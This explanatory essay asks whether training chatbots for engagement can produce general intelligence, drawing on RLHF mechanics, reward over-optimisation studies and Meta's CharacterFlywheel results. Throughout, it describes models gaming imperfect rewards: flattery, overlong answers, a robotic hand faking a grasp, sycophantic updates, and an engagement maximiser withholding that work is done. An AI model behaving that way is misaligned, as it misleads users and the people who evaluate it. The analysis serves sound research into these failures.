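# Whether engagement-maximised chatbot models can lead to general intelligence

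## What is an engagement-maximised chatbot, and what counts as general intelligence?

A chatbot is a program that answers people in conversation. Current chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, neural networks that produce text one small piece at a time. Engagement is how much people use such a product, and companies measure it in visits, messages, time spent or the rate at which users return. An engagement-maximised model is one whose later stages of training are steered mainly by signals that predict those numbers. For example, Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes models for social chat that the company kept refining on live traffic. The company measured the breadth and depth of engagement in week-long A/B tests, which give randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a product and compare what they do.

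General intelligence, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is roughly the ability of one AI system to do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Some AI researchers and critics argue that pleasing users and bringing them back is the wrong way to build it. Others reply that a popular product supplies data, tests and money, which can still make models more capable. The two sides often misunderstand each other, partly because "training a model on what users like" can mean several procedures.

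### How a chatbot learns to answer

Suppose a user had a taxable income of $26,000 in 2024 and asks a chatbot how much US federal income tax that comes to. The user files as a head of household, which broadly means an unmarried person who keeps up a home for a child or other dependant.

A chatbot's training begins with pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. It picks up tax brackets and arithmetic along the way, but not the habit of answering questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a purely pretrained model, which was given the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, then what look like scraps of web pages, including a deadline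 under a gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through the later stages of training, answered in two tidy sentences.

Those later stages are called post-training, which Lambert divides into three methods. In instruction tuning, developers show the model good answers to imitate, such as worked replies to tax questions. In preference tuning, people compare replies, and training pushes the model towards the kind they favour. This largely affects style, though it also improves capability somewhat. The newest method uses verifiable rewards, which are scores based on checking the result. For a tax question, a program could compare the model's final figure with the correct one.

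Preference tuning needs a closer look, because engagement can enter there. The model drafts two replies to the tax question and somebody picks one. After many such picks, developers train a reward model, a second model that gives any reply a number for how well people would rate it. The usual formula, called Bradley–Terry, turns two scores into a predicted choice:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

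If the scores are equal, people should be equally likely to pick either reply. If A leads by one point, people should pick it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices people made. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the language model writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. No person needs to read those replies, which makes the method cheap to run at scale but also risky. Lambert warns that the reward is at best a proxy and that the process is prone to over-optimisation, which means pushing a proxy so far that the thing it stands for stops improving or gets worse.

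The same training loop would work just as well with a reward model that predicts whether the user will come back tomorrow. An engagement-maximised model can have the same pretraining and algorithms as any other chatbot and differ only in what it is rewarded for.

One view is that post-training only draws out abilities a model already gained in pretraining. This has some support, since changing only the post-training of OLMoE, a small open model, raised its average on common benchmarks from 35 to 48. But Lambert expects the view to hold only for light post-training, and frontier laboratories now spend a growing share of their computing on reinforcement learning. The choice of score therefore matters more to capability than it did when post-training mainly shaped a model's tone and style.

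### Four ways to score a reply

Suppose that in its chatty draft, the chatbot adds 10% of the first $16,550 to 12% of the remaining $9,450 to get $2,789, compliments the user on being so organised, and offers to look for credits that might reduce the bill. In its terse draft, it explains in two lines that the tax authority, the IRS, requires people with taxable income below $100,000 to use its printed Tax Table, which gives $2,792.

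The figures come from a real test, *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025), which gave models the data for 51 invented tax returns and compared their answers, line by line, with the correct output of a tax engine, software that computes a return by fixed rules. On one return, Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from that year, did the same sum as the chatty draft and got $2,789. The tax table works in $50 bands, and the table's figure matches the tax on the middle of the band, $26,025. The model's calculation looked sensible, but its answer was $3 too low, and the grading program marked it wrong.

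A developer can also score the two drafts by what the user does next. Clicks, further messages and return visits are user signals, meaning actions the product records as feedback. The chatty draft wins on this measure because it ends with an offer and will probably get a reply. User signals are plentiful and easy to collect, but hard to interpret. A second message can mean that the user is pleased, is confused or has spotted a mistake. Somebody who got the right number in two lines and closed the app leaves much the same record as somebody who gave up.

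Showing the user both drafts and asking which is better gets a more deliberate verdict, but people ask about tax because they do not know the answer. They can judge tone, clarity and apparent effort, and the chatty draft shows its working. Many users would reasonably choose it even though its tax answer is wrong.

An accountant would know about the table and prefer the terse draft. A good one would also fault both drafts for never asking whether the user qualifies as a head of household, while a hurried one might overlook the $3. Experts are slow and expensive, so developers often write the expert's criteria down as a rubric and have another model apply it. The resulting score doesn't measure anything the rubric omits. Vals AI's *tax agent bench* uses this method on 193 private questions, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 leads it with 77.64%.

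The remaining option is to check the result against the tax engine, where the terse draft passes and the chatty one fails, regardless of how people rate the prose. A person still has to decide what counts as a pass. Bock and colleagues also reported a lenient score that allowed errors of up to $5 a line, and the chatty draft's tax figure passes on that measure. This change alone raised the best model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 32% of returns correct to 52%. Checking the final figure also doesn't show whether a draft asked the question about filing status that the accountant wanted, although a well-designed test can measure some of this. In a tax test by Columbia University's DAPLab, the model starts with facts missing and has to get them from a simulated taxpayer, who answers only the specific question asked. Claude Fable 5.1 reached the right final return in 81.8% of cases. Claude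 Opus 5.5 did best on the harder measure, getting every accountant-labelled field right in 64.0% of cases.

So the chatty draft may well do better on both of the users' scores and worse on the other two. The two pairs of scores can sometimes agree, though. A user whose tax software rejects the figure might go elsewhere next year, so return visits would partly reflect accuracy, but they would not reflect a $3 error that nobody notices.

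### What counts as general intelligence

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at most economically valuable work. To meet this definition, an AI system that prepares tax returns would have to do so largely on its own and better than people do, and then do the same across most other paid work. This standard is demanding, but it has the advantage of referring to something measurable.

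In *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) object that some marks of intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, have no clear price, and that realising economic value takes deployment, which law or custom can block for reasons unrelated to ability. They instead propose levels based on how well a system performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. A "Competent AGI" performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile. Skilled adults are those who can do the task in question, so a system answering a tax question would be compared with people who can do taxes. They think Competent AGI is the closest match to most earlier definitions, and they place OpenAI's definition two levels higher, at "Exceptional".

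*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition on tests of human intelligence. It defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten abilities, including mathematics, working memory and visual processing, each worth 10% of the total score. The definition covers the reading and arithmetic needed to prepare a tax return but not the task itself, since it is meant to measure human-level AI rather than "economy-level" AI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. The most useful result is how unevenly GPT-5 performed across the abilities, because a single total hides this. It earned full marks in mathematics but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience.

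The choice of definition affects how promising engagement looks as a route to general intelligence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's follow-up to the levels, lists ten faculties on which to compare AI systems with a broad sample of adults, including social cognition. Learning from the reactions of millions of people could plausibly help with that. A company that wants users to return also has a reason to improve its chatbot's memory, because people dislike repeating themselves. It has much less reason to care whether the model can solve an unfamiliar puzzle. OpenAI's definition is based on paid work, so charm matters less under it and accuracy in tasks such as filling in a tax form matters more.

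Burnell and colleagues also separate what a system can do from what it tends to do. Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy, is at least partly a tendency. A well-known example is a 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. A flattering model may still be able to give the correct answer of $2,792. If engagement training changes only the tendency, other training can still bring out the capability, and a poor answer to a user is weak evidence that the capability is gone.

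After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither of them named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. The results are still impressive. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps. A stronger internal OpenAI model produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and verify. However, Astra scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench.

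Researchers interpret this record differently. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks AGI came with the first large language models because they were general, though not yet very good. Joscha Bach, who helped found the field, replies that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind puts AGI two to three years away, according to 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, a Chinese report on an interview with the Wall Street Journal. His test is whether a system given only the science known before 1901 can derive Einstein's papers of 1905. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to become superhuman at some kinds of engineering within a few years, but not dramatically different in nature.

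Anyone who sides with Brockman can still ask what part engagement played in getting there.

### Three versions of the question

No leading laboratory trains only for engagement. In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist credits progress mainly to growing computing power and describes models that learn to reason and achieve goals through reinforcement learning. The company's three stated priorities are an automated AI researcher, the benefits of science and economic growth, and a "personal AGI" for everyone. A chief scientist is not a neutral source on the company's motives, but the training methods fit the description. Even *CharacterFlywheel*, which is about as close to engagement-only training as published work gets, also assessed safety and how well the model kept to an assigned character. Any model of this kind also starts from pretraining, which rewards predicting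 text and involves no users.

The live dispute is therefore about what engagement training adds to the rest, what it costs, and what it pays for. It comes in three versions, and a person can consistently answer no to one and yes to another:

1. **Can maximising engagement itself produce general intelligence?** In the tax example, would chasing return visits ever teach the model to use the Tax Table?
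2. **Can feedback from a product's users make models more capable?** A user who writes back that the tax software expected $2,792 has handed the developer a useful correction, if the developer can find it among the thumbs-ups. Optimists hope for a product feedback loop, in which use yields data that improves the next model, which attracts more use.
3. **Does a popular chatbot pay for the research that gets there?** Here the user's opinion of the reply need not enter training at all. The subscription fee could pay for the accountants, the tax engine and the computers.

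## Why would engagement be the wrong thing to optimise?

Critics answer the first version of the question with a firm no. They accept that engagement training changes a model, and argue that it improves the wrong things. Their case comes down to four premises:

1. Users reward what they can judge in a few seconds.
2. They cannot judge work that is beyond their own competence.
3. Most everyday requests are easy, so a capable model learns little from them.
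4. A model picks up flattery and formatting before it picks up anything that takes understanding.

If all four claims hold, a model trained on engagement keeps getting better at pleasing people but stops getting more intelligent, or even becomes less intelligent. The claims about competence and flattery are well supported. The claim about snap judgements is true of some user signals but not others, and the claim about easy requests has surprisingly little evidence.

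### Who makes the argument

The best-known critic of optimising for engagement is Edwin Chen, who founded and runs Surge AI, a company that sells training data made by people. In *The $1B AI company training ChatGPT, Claude & Gemini*, a December 2025 episode of Lenny's Podcast, Chen said the industry was teaching models to "chase dopamine instead of truth". He described spending half an hour perfecting an email with Claude's help, then realising after he sent it that the email hadn't mattered. Chen asks whether people, if they thought about it, would choose a model that can always suggest twenty more improvements or one that tells them the email is fine and to get on with their day. The first model would score much higher on a company's engagement metrics.

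Chen has a financial interest in this argument, because Surge sells alternatives to clicks as training data: expert ratings, rubrics, programs that check answers, and practice environments for reinforcement learning. Unsupervised Learning's *CEO of Surge AI Edwin Chen on Why Frontier Labs Are Diverging* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google as clients, and Lenny's Newsletter's *The 100-person AI lab that became Anthropic and Google's secret weapon* puts the firm's revenue above $1 billion in a year. This interest is a reason to discount his anecdotes, such as the one about a leading laboratory whose models got worse for 6 to 12 months without anyone knowing, but not his argument, which anyone can check.

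Critics with quite different targets make similar complaints. A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI will never build AGI*, blames ChatGPT's habit of validating its users on training for approval instead of truth. That is far from enough to support the forecast in its title, since OpenAI also trains its models to reason and achieve goals. Hua and Raley (2026), in *Optimization Is Not All You Need*, object to judging language by any single number, including benchmark scores as well as engagement, so their objection would also count against automatic tests. Marcus (2025), in *Three years on, ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to*, doubts that large language models as such will lead to AGI. Someone could reject that view and still accept Chen's argument about dopamine.

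John Schulman led the human-feedback work that produced ChatGPT and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, an AI company. In an interview with Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, he described a cycle in which a new model arrives, people are astonished and call it AGI, and then it "starts to feel dumb after a month or so". Schulman puts this down to areas where the model's judgement is weak or where it cannot check its own work well enough. He was explaining why progress might take longer than expected, not discussing engagement, but his remark also bears on how long people need to judge a model.

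### What users can judge

A thumbs-up records a user's reaction to one reply, usually before they have used it. If people need a month to discover a model's weak spots, very few thumbs-ups will reflect those weak spots. Chen makes the same complaint about public leaderboards. According to Briefly's *Surge AI CEO says he worries that companies are optimizing*, he describes their voters as "not carefully reading".

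But engagement also includes slower signals, such as subscription renewals, which critics tend to overlook. Somebody who renews after a month has had time to notice the chatbot's mistakes. It is hard, though, to work out which replies led to that decision. If a user sends 300 messages in a month and then cancels, the cancellation doesn't show which of the 300 replies to change. Across many users, a company can still learn which of two finished models people stay with, as Meta does in its week-long A/B tests. These comparisons are much too coarse to teach a model how to use the Tax Table. A company can try to fill the gap by training a reward model to predict which kinds of reply tend to come before a return visit, but the reward model will then give high scores to whatever those replies have in common, which could easily be their tone.

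Quick signals are shallow, and slow ones are hard to trace to a cause. Chen's email suggests that even an expert who is paying attention can give a misleading signal, since he was a satisfied user for the whole half hour.

The premise about competence is stronger. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes an early experiment in which a robotic hand learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. The raters wanted a grasp, but they could only reward what looked like one to them. Similarly, the user who prefers the chatty tax answer can only reward what looks like a good answer to them.

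The usual reply is that checking work is easier than doing it. Plenty of people who can't write a program can see that one crashes. That's fair, and it limits the premise to work whose faults stay hidden from the user. But this still includes a lot of work, such as a summary of a contract nobody else will read, an explanation of a blood test, or the tax return with the $3 error.

The premise also counts against relying only on human opinion, which is a broader conclusion than some critics want. Surge's raters are specialists who run the code and work through the physics equations, so they can judge much harder work than a casual user can. But when a system is better than every available expert at some task, no one can reliably rate it by reading its answers. Engagement is the form of human opinion that reaches this limit first.

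### Are everyday requests too easy?

There is a simple mathematical reason to worry about easy requests. If a model gets a task right with probability p, then learning whether it succeeded this time provides, on average,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

The result of a task that a model gets right 50% of the time carries one bit of information, the same as the toss of a fair coin. At a success rate of 90% the result carries 0.47 bits, and at 99% only 0.08, because it is almost never a surprise. Results also carry little information when the model nearly always fails. The most instructive tasks are therefore those the model gets right about half the time, and as models improve, fewer everyday requests fall in that range.

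It is unclear whether users mostly ask easy questions. One of the better public collections of chatbot requests comes from a site where visitors compare models. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses 1,000 opening messages from it in an experiment and describes the collection as highly diverse, with topics including code and mathematics. People who visit a site to compare chatbots probably ask harder questions than most, so this doesn't establish what ordinary users ask.

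It may not matter much that most requests are easy. If only one request in a thousand is hard, a product that handles a billion requests a day still receives a million hard ones, more than any laboratory could commission from experts. However, these requests come without answers, and the people who send them often can't judge the replies well. The premise about easy requests is therefore weak by itself and depends mostly on the premise about users' competence.

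### Why flattery comes first

A model can learn the wrong lesson from honest feedback. Suppose that longer answers are usually better among the examples people have rated. A reward model trained on those examples will score longer answers higher, and a language model trained against it will write longer answers, even well past the point where length helps. Gao and colleagues saw this in some of their other experiments, where trained models wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been preferable.

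There is some evidence that models learn to exploit simple features, such as length, first. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train the language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. Smaller models relied more on length, as did models that training had changed only slightly. Correcting for length did not fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so developers can't count on solving the problem by removing one shortcut from the score.

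To say how far training has moved a model, researchers use a quantity called KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence. It compares the probability that the new model gives to each reply with the probability that the old model gave it:

KL = Σ P_new(reply) × log [P_new(reply) / P_old(reply)]

The sum covers every possible reply. It measures how much more likely each reply has become, on a logarithmic scale, averaged over the replies the new model writes. If nothing has changed, the KL divergence is zero. Suppose the old model opened 10% of its replies with a compliment, the new one opens 90% of them that way, and nothing else is different. The KL divergence is then 0.9 × log 9 + 0.1 × log(1/9), or about 1.76. This section uses natural logarithms except where it counts bits, so the unit here is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits.

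This measure helps explain why models learn flattery so easily. To make a model always do something that it used to do in a fraction p of its replies, training has to move it by at least log(1/p) nats. That minimum is 2.3 nats for a compliment that used to appear in one reply out of ten, and 13.8 nats for a correct solution that the model used to produce once in a million attempts. Hua and Raley point out that the measure is also asymmetric, because making a model write something it would never have written before takes a huge shift, while making it stop writing something rare takes almost none.

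If a compliment raises the score as much as a solution to a hard problem, the model will learn to give compliments first. A large enough reward for the solution would reverse that order, and reinforcement learning can build on a rare success over many steps as long as the success reliably scores higher. User ratings often don't meet that condition, because a user who can't tell a right solution from a wrong one won't rate the right one higher.

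### How a rising score can hide a falling one

Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a model is optimised further and further against an imperfect score. Using human judgement would have required an enormous number of ratings, so they substituted a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and called its output the "gold" score. They used it to label the better reply in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against the smaller reward models and tracked how the gold score changed.

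At first both scores went up. Later the small model's score continued to climb while the gold score fell. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the gold score well:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, so it measures how far training has moved the model. α describes how much each step helps initially, and β how quickly optimising the stand-in score moves the model away from the real goal. Gao and colleagues note that the formula probably fails very close to the starting point.

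With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the true score peaks at about 1.36, at a distance of about 2.7. The slope of the curve, α − β − β log d, equals zero there because log d = 1. The true score returns to zero when log d = 2, at a distance of about 7.4. The table also includes a stand-in score that rises by one point per unit of distance. That rate is illustrative, but Gao and colleagues found that stand-in scores eventually rose in roughly a straight line.

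| Distance d | KL divergence (nats) | Stand-in score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.31 |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 2.7 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.98 |
| 7.4 | 54.6 | 7.4 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | −1.51 |

A developer who watches only the stand-in score sees steady progress throughout the table, but by a distance of 7.4 the model is no better than when training began, and after that it is worse.

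Gao and colleagues think the true score falls mainly because training moves the model towards replies unlike any the reward model has learned from, where its rules of thumb (longer is better, say) no longer hold. Random errors in the ratings would not normally cause this fall. If the stand-in were just the true score plus well-behaved noise, some of the optimisation would be wasted on the noise, but the true score would keep rising.

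Better reward models help a good deal. In the experiments, β shrank as the reward model grew. If β falls from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example, the peak moves to a distance of about 4.5 and rises to about 1.8. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 learned almost nothing. Subtracting a penalty for KL divergence from the reward, a common precaution, had much the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the true score at any given distance. A developer can't tell when to stop from engagement figures alone, because they don't measure the true score.

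A live product has one real advantage here, because it can keep collecting fresh feedback. Gao and colleagues worked out what should happen if a developer splits the same distance into k rounds and trains a new reward model for each:

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

With four rounds, the best achievable score in the example quadruples, from 1.36 to about 5.4. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues say it can hold only up to some number of rounds. But a company with millions of users could retrain its reward model often, and critics who cite the original curve rarely mention this.

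Fresh feedback corrects the gap between predicted clicks and real clicks. The formula does not cover a second gap, between real clicks and good work. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up treats the ratings as correct by definition and leaves out cases like the robotic hand. If users keep preferring the chatty tax answer, an up-to-date reward model will keep correctly predicting that they prefer it.

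### What later work found

The same pattern appears in methods that don't use a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues fitted the same formula to these methods, using GPT-4 to judge how often a trained model's answers beat human-written ones. The formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Leaving out the reward model therefore doesn't avoid the problem, because the model can still learn the wrong things from the human choices it trains on.

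Aouad and colleagues asked how much extra data would help. In their mathematical model, the improvement that training can get out of people's choices grows no faster than

√(min{log M, K}),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. When data is the constraint, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by about 41%, and going from a million to a billion raises it by only another 22%. The distance that a developer can safely move the model grows slowly as well, roughly as log M. On that rule, having a billion comparisons instead of a million allows only about 7 more nats.

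They then tested the idea on real networks. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the choices. Smaller models learned from 600 to 300,000 of these choices, then picked the best of up to 8,192 replies to each request. The square-root-of-log curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the best results, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the flattening is more certain than the exact shape of the curve. The trend held when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the choices.

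These results only cover selecting from replies that a model can already write. The theory also treats the quality of each reply as independent of the others, whereas a real model can learn something general from one example, and the experiment had no human participants. With those reservations, the results count against the idea that a large volume of feedback makes up for weak signals. A chatbot with a billion users has a smaller advantage over a careful laboratory than you would expect from its number of users.

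All of these experiments used a model as the judge, so the failed twelfth version of Meta's social chatbot is a more direct test of what happens with real users. Gao and colleagues also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model on purpose, and that the curves might not hold for systems that could.

### Would a perfect engagement maximiser be intelligent?

The best reply to the critics is that, even if they are mostly right, a chatbot would need general intelligence to maximise engagement perfectly. To keep people coming back year after year, it would have to work out what they wanted, sometimes before they knew it themselves. It would also have to fix their code, teach their children algebra and get their taxes right, since a user who received a letter from the IRS would have good reason to try another chatbot. Almost any goal requires general intelligence if a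 system pursues it well enough in a complicated world, and this one involves dealing with people and all their problems.

Experts might be wrong about engagement, as they were about predicting the next piece of text, which also looked like far too narrow an aim. Charlie O'Neill, who heads model training at the company Baseten, contrasts text prediction with DeepMind's earlier plan to solve intelligence through games. *我们距离RSI还有多远*, 张's Chinese report on the conversation with Schulman, says O'Neill regards the switch to text prediction by Alec Radford of OpenAI as a flash of human intuition, not a product of optimisation.

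I think the reply is correct about the best possible chatbot, but it doesn't establish whether training would ever produce one. Training starts with an existing model and makes small changes that immediately raise its engagement score. A mediocre model can raise its score a little by adding a compliment, and a little more by ending on a question, without mastering the tax code as a perfect maximiser might need to.

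Text prediction has easy gains too, since a model can learn spelling and common phrases long before it can do arithmetic. But those gains run out. Once a model has good grammar, improving it further adds almost nothing to its predictions, and to predict the last line of a worked tax return it has to get the sum right. The text is also fixed, so being charming doesn't improve the prediction. When a chatbot can't easily become more accurate, though, it can still become warmer or offer users one more thing to talk about, and engagement may well go up.

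This disagreement depends on how soon people tire of the tricks. If they tire quickly, further gains in engagement would have to come from solving harder problems, and the comparison with text prediction would be a good one. Schulman's month of disillusionment is a small hint that they do, as people seem to notice when an impressive model isn't that useful. But noticing takes them weeks, while a compliment increases engagement immediately.

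A perfect engagement maximiser would also have different aims from a perfect assistant. It would know that Chen's email was finished and would have a reason not to say so. This is a serious objection to the product but not to its intelligence, because knowing exactly when to stop helping and choosing not to takes at least as much understanding as stopping. Critics overstate their case when they treat the two objections as one.

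### How much can a click teach?

Another common complaint, that user signals contain too little information, applies at least as much to pass-or-fail checks on code, which developers have found very useful. A click and a check each carry at most one bit. An hour's work on a difficult program may produce only one such bit, while a popular chatbot collects millions of clicks in that hour. If only the number of bits mattered, engagement would be by far the better signal.

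A training signal with more information can even make a model learn less well. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, uses this to explain why reinforcement learning has worked better than many people expected. According to 张, Millidge says that a model imitating a worked solution has to match all of the text, so incidental wording obscures the part that matters. Reinforcement learning gives the model much less information, only whether the answer was right, but nearly all of it is useful.

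Reliability matters more, but its effect depends on whether mistakes are random or shared. In the noisy experiment by Aouad and colleagues, 33.6% of the choices differed from what the judge would have picked without noise. If mistakes at that rate were completely random, each comparison would provide about 0.08 bits, and roughly 13 would provide as much information as one clean comparison. The real loss was probably smaller, since the mistakes fell mostly on pairs of similar quality. A popular product gets enough clicks to make up for this loss, because random mistakes cancel out.

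Mistakes that users share do not cancel out when their votes are combined. Suppose 60% of users prefer the chatty tax answer with the wrong figure. A single vote will favour the wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority of 11 votes about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 votes about 98% of the time. Collecting more votes therefore makes the developer more confident in an error that running the tax engine once would have revealed.

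It also matters whether the training signal still works as tasks get harder. If a developer can reliably check the results, they can give a model a problem it solves once in a hundred attempts and score every attempt, even if a typical user couldn't follow the solution. Clicks stop being informative much sooner, because users who find both replies acceptable choose between them on style.

Checks still miss qualities that nobody knows how to check, and Chen, who is a critic of optimising for engagement, makes the same complaint. He finds it odd that models can win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but have trouble reading PDFs, which he attributes to problems with objective answers being much easier to train on. He also gives the example of an eight-line poem about the moon. A program can count the lines and look for the word "moon", but it will pass many bad poems. A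 reader's reaction is unreliable, but it depends at least partly on whether the poem is good.

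## What happens to a model's other abilities when it is trained for engagement?

Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* gives benchmark scores for 13 successive versions of a chatbot trained to be engaging, which makes it the best public evidence on this question. The early versions scored well below an ordinary model of the same size, especially in difficult mathematics. Most scores then recovered while engagement kept rising. The one version that Meta clearly over-optimised became less engaging but hardly changed on most benchmarks. Critics of engagement training would have predicted a steadier decline, but the project was not designed to isolate the effect of engagement training on the scores.

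### How Meta trained for engagement

The product lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built seven versions of the model before the public launch in July 2024 and eight more by the following spring, repeating roughly the same cycle each time.

The cycle starts with Meta sampling conversations from the current version, filtering them for privacy and safety, and dropping near-duplicates. No character can supply more than 3% of the sample. Annotators then read a conversation, or hold one themselves, and judge which of two possible replies is more engaging. Meta discards some pairs whose replies differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model doesn't simply learn to score replies by those features.

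The reward model learns from these rankings through the Bradley–Terry formula, written σ here. Training tries to make this loss as small as possible:

L = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

Here x is the character's description and the conversation so far, y_c is the reply the annotator chose, y_r is the one they rejected, and r is the reward model's score. The loss is high when the reward model gave the annotator's choice a low probability. If the two replies have equal scores, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.31 if the chosen reply scores one point higher than the rejected one and rises to 1.31 if it scores one point lower.

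It is hard to predict which responses people will find engaging. Meta's reward model from December 2024 agreed with annotators on about 75% of pairs of responses from existing conversations and 65% of pairs from live ones. Earlier reward models did much worse on rankings that Meta collected after training them, and were often little better than chance on live conversations. A company that trains for engagement therefore has to keep collecting new rankings.

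Meta also trained models to predict what users would do. One estimates the probability that a user will write again within ten minutes, and another the probability of a thumbs-up. If p is the predicted probability and s is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the loss is −[s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p)], which again penalises confident mistakes.

These user signals had problems that the annotators' rankings did not. Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question, so the model scored long answers above questions about what the user meant. Users also tended to react at the end of a conversation, during the thanks and good nights, so the model learned to score flattery highly. And thumbs-up rates varied so much between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and requests for pictures, that a model could predict them fairly well from the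 type alone. Meta decided these models were unsuitable as rewards in reinforcement learning. It used only the predictions of continued chat and thumbs-ups, and only as extra scores when choosing examples for the chatbot to imitate.

To choose those examples, Meta has a model write several replies to a real user's message and keeps the highest-scoring one if its score is above a set threshold. The chatbot has 70 billion parameters, but some of the candidate replies come from models with 405 billion, so it learns partly from larger models. Meta trains it to imitate the selected replies and examples from Llama's ordinary post-training, then does a small round of preference tuning, mostly to fix urgent safety and style problems.

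In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes new replies to fixed conversation histories. This stage optimises one reply at a time, so it doesn't directly reward a good conversation of fifty messages. The choice of histories matters a lot. In one A/B test, using chats from the latest version instead of older ones raised depth of engagement by 10.6%.

### How much did engagement rise?

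In its seven-day A/B tests, Meta usually gave 10% of traffic to the new model and 10% to the old one. It used two measures:

- **Breadth** is the share of days on which a user was active, averaged over all users in the group.
- **Depth** is the total amount of activity, such as messages sent, divided by the number of users who were active at all.

Suppose a group has four users. In one week, one chats every day and sends 60 messages, one chats on two days and sends 10, and the others never open the app. Breadth is (7/7 + 2/7 + 0 + 0) / 4, or about 0.32, and depth is 70 / 2 = 35 messages per active user. If the lighter user stops chatting, breadth falls to 0.25 but depth rises to 60. Depth alone could therefore reward a model for driving away casual users.

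The table shows the change in each measure for the eight versions after launch. The last two columns show how often the reward model scored the new version's replies higher than the previous version's, first on users' chats and then on internal ones.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user chats | Win rate, internal chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
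| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Meta's appendix shows that seven of the eight versions gained in breadth and seven in depth, but only six gained in both, although Meta's main claim is that seven did. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, and several of the smaller changes are within the margin of error. Even so, if the gains multiplied from one version to the next, breadth would have risen by about 21% overall and depth by about 74%. The tests each lasted a week, so they can't show how much of each gain persisted.

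Some of the gains had little to do with better conversation. Version 9 could draw pictures on request, and Meta found that this feature raised breadth by 1.7%, which was the version's entire gain. Version 10 could send pictures without being asked, which Meta calls the main reason for that version's improvement.

Engagement training did not at first produce an unusually engaging model. Version 7 won only 46.2% of human comparisons with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model.

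### What went wrong with version 12?

Version 12 shows over-optimisation with real users. On user chats, the reward model scored its replies higher than the older version's 70.7% of the time, the highest rate of any version, yet depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed. On internal chats, the older version's replies scored higher more often. Meta concluded that training had fitted the chatbot too closely to the reward model's data and pushed it towards replies that the reward model couldn't score reliably.

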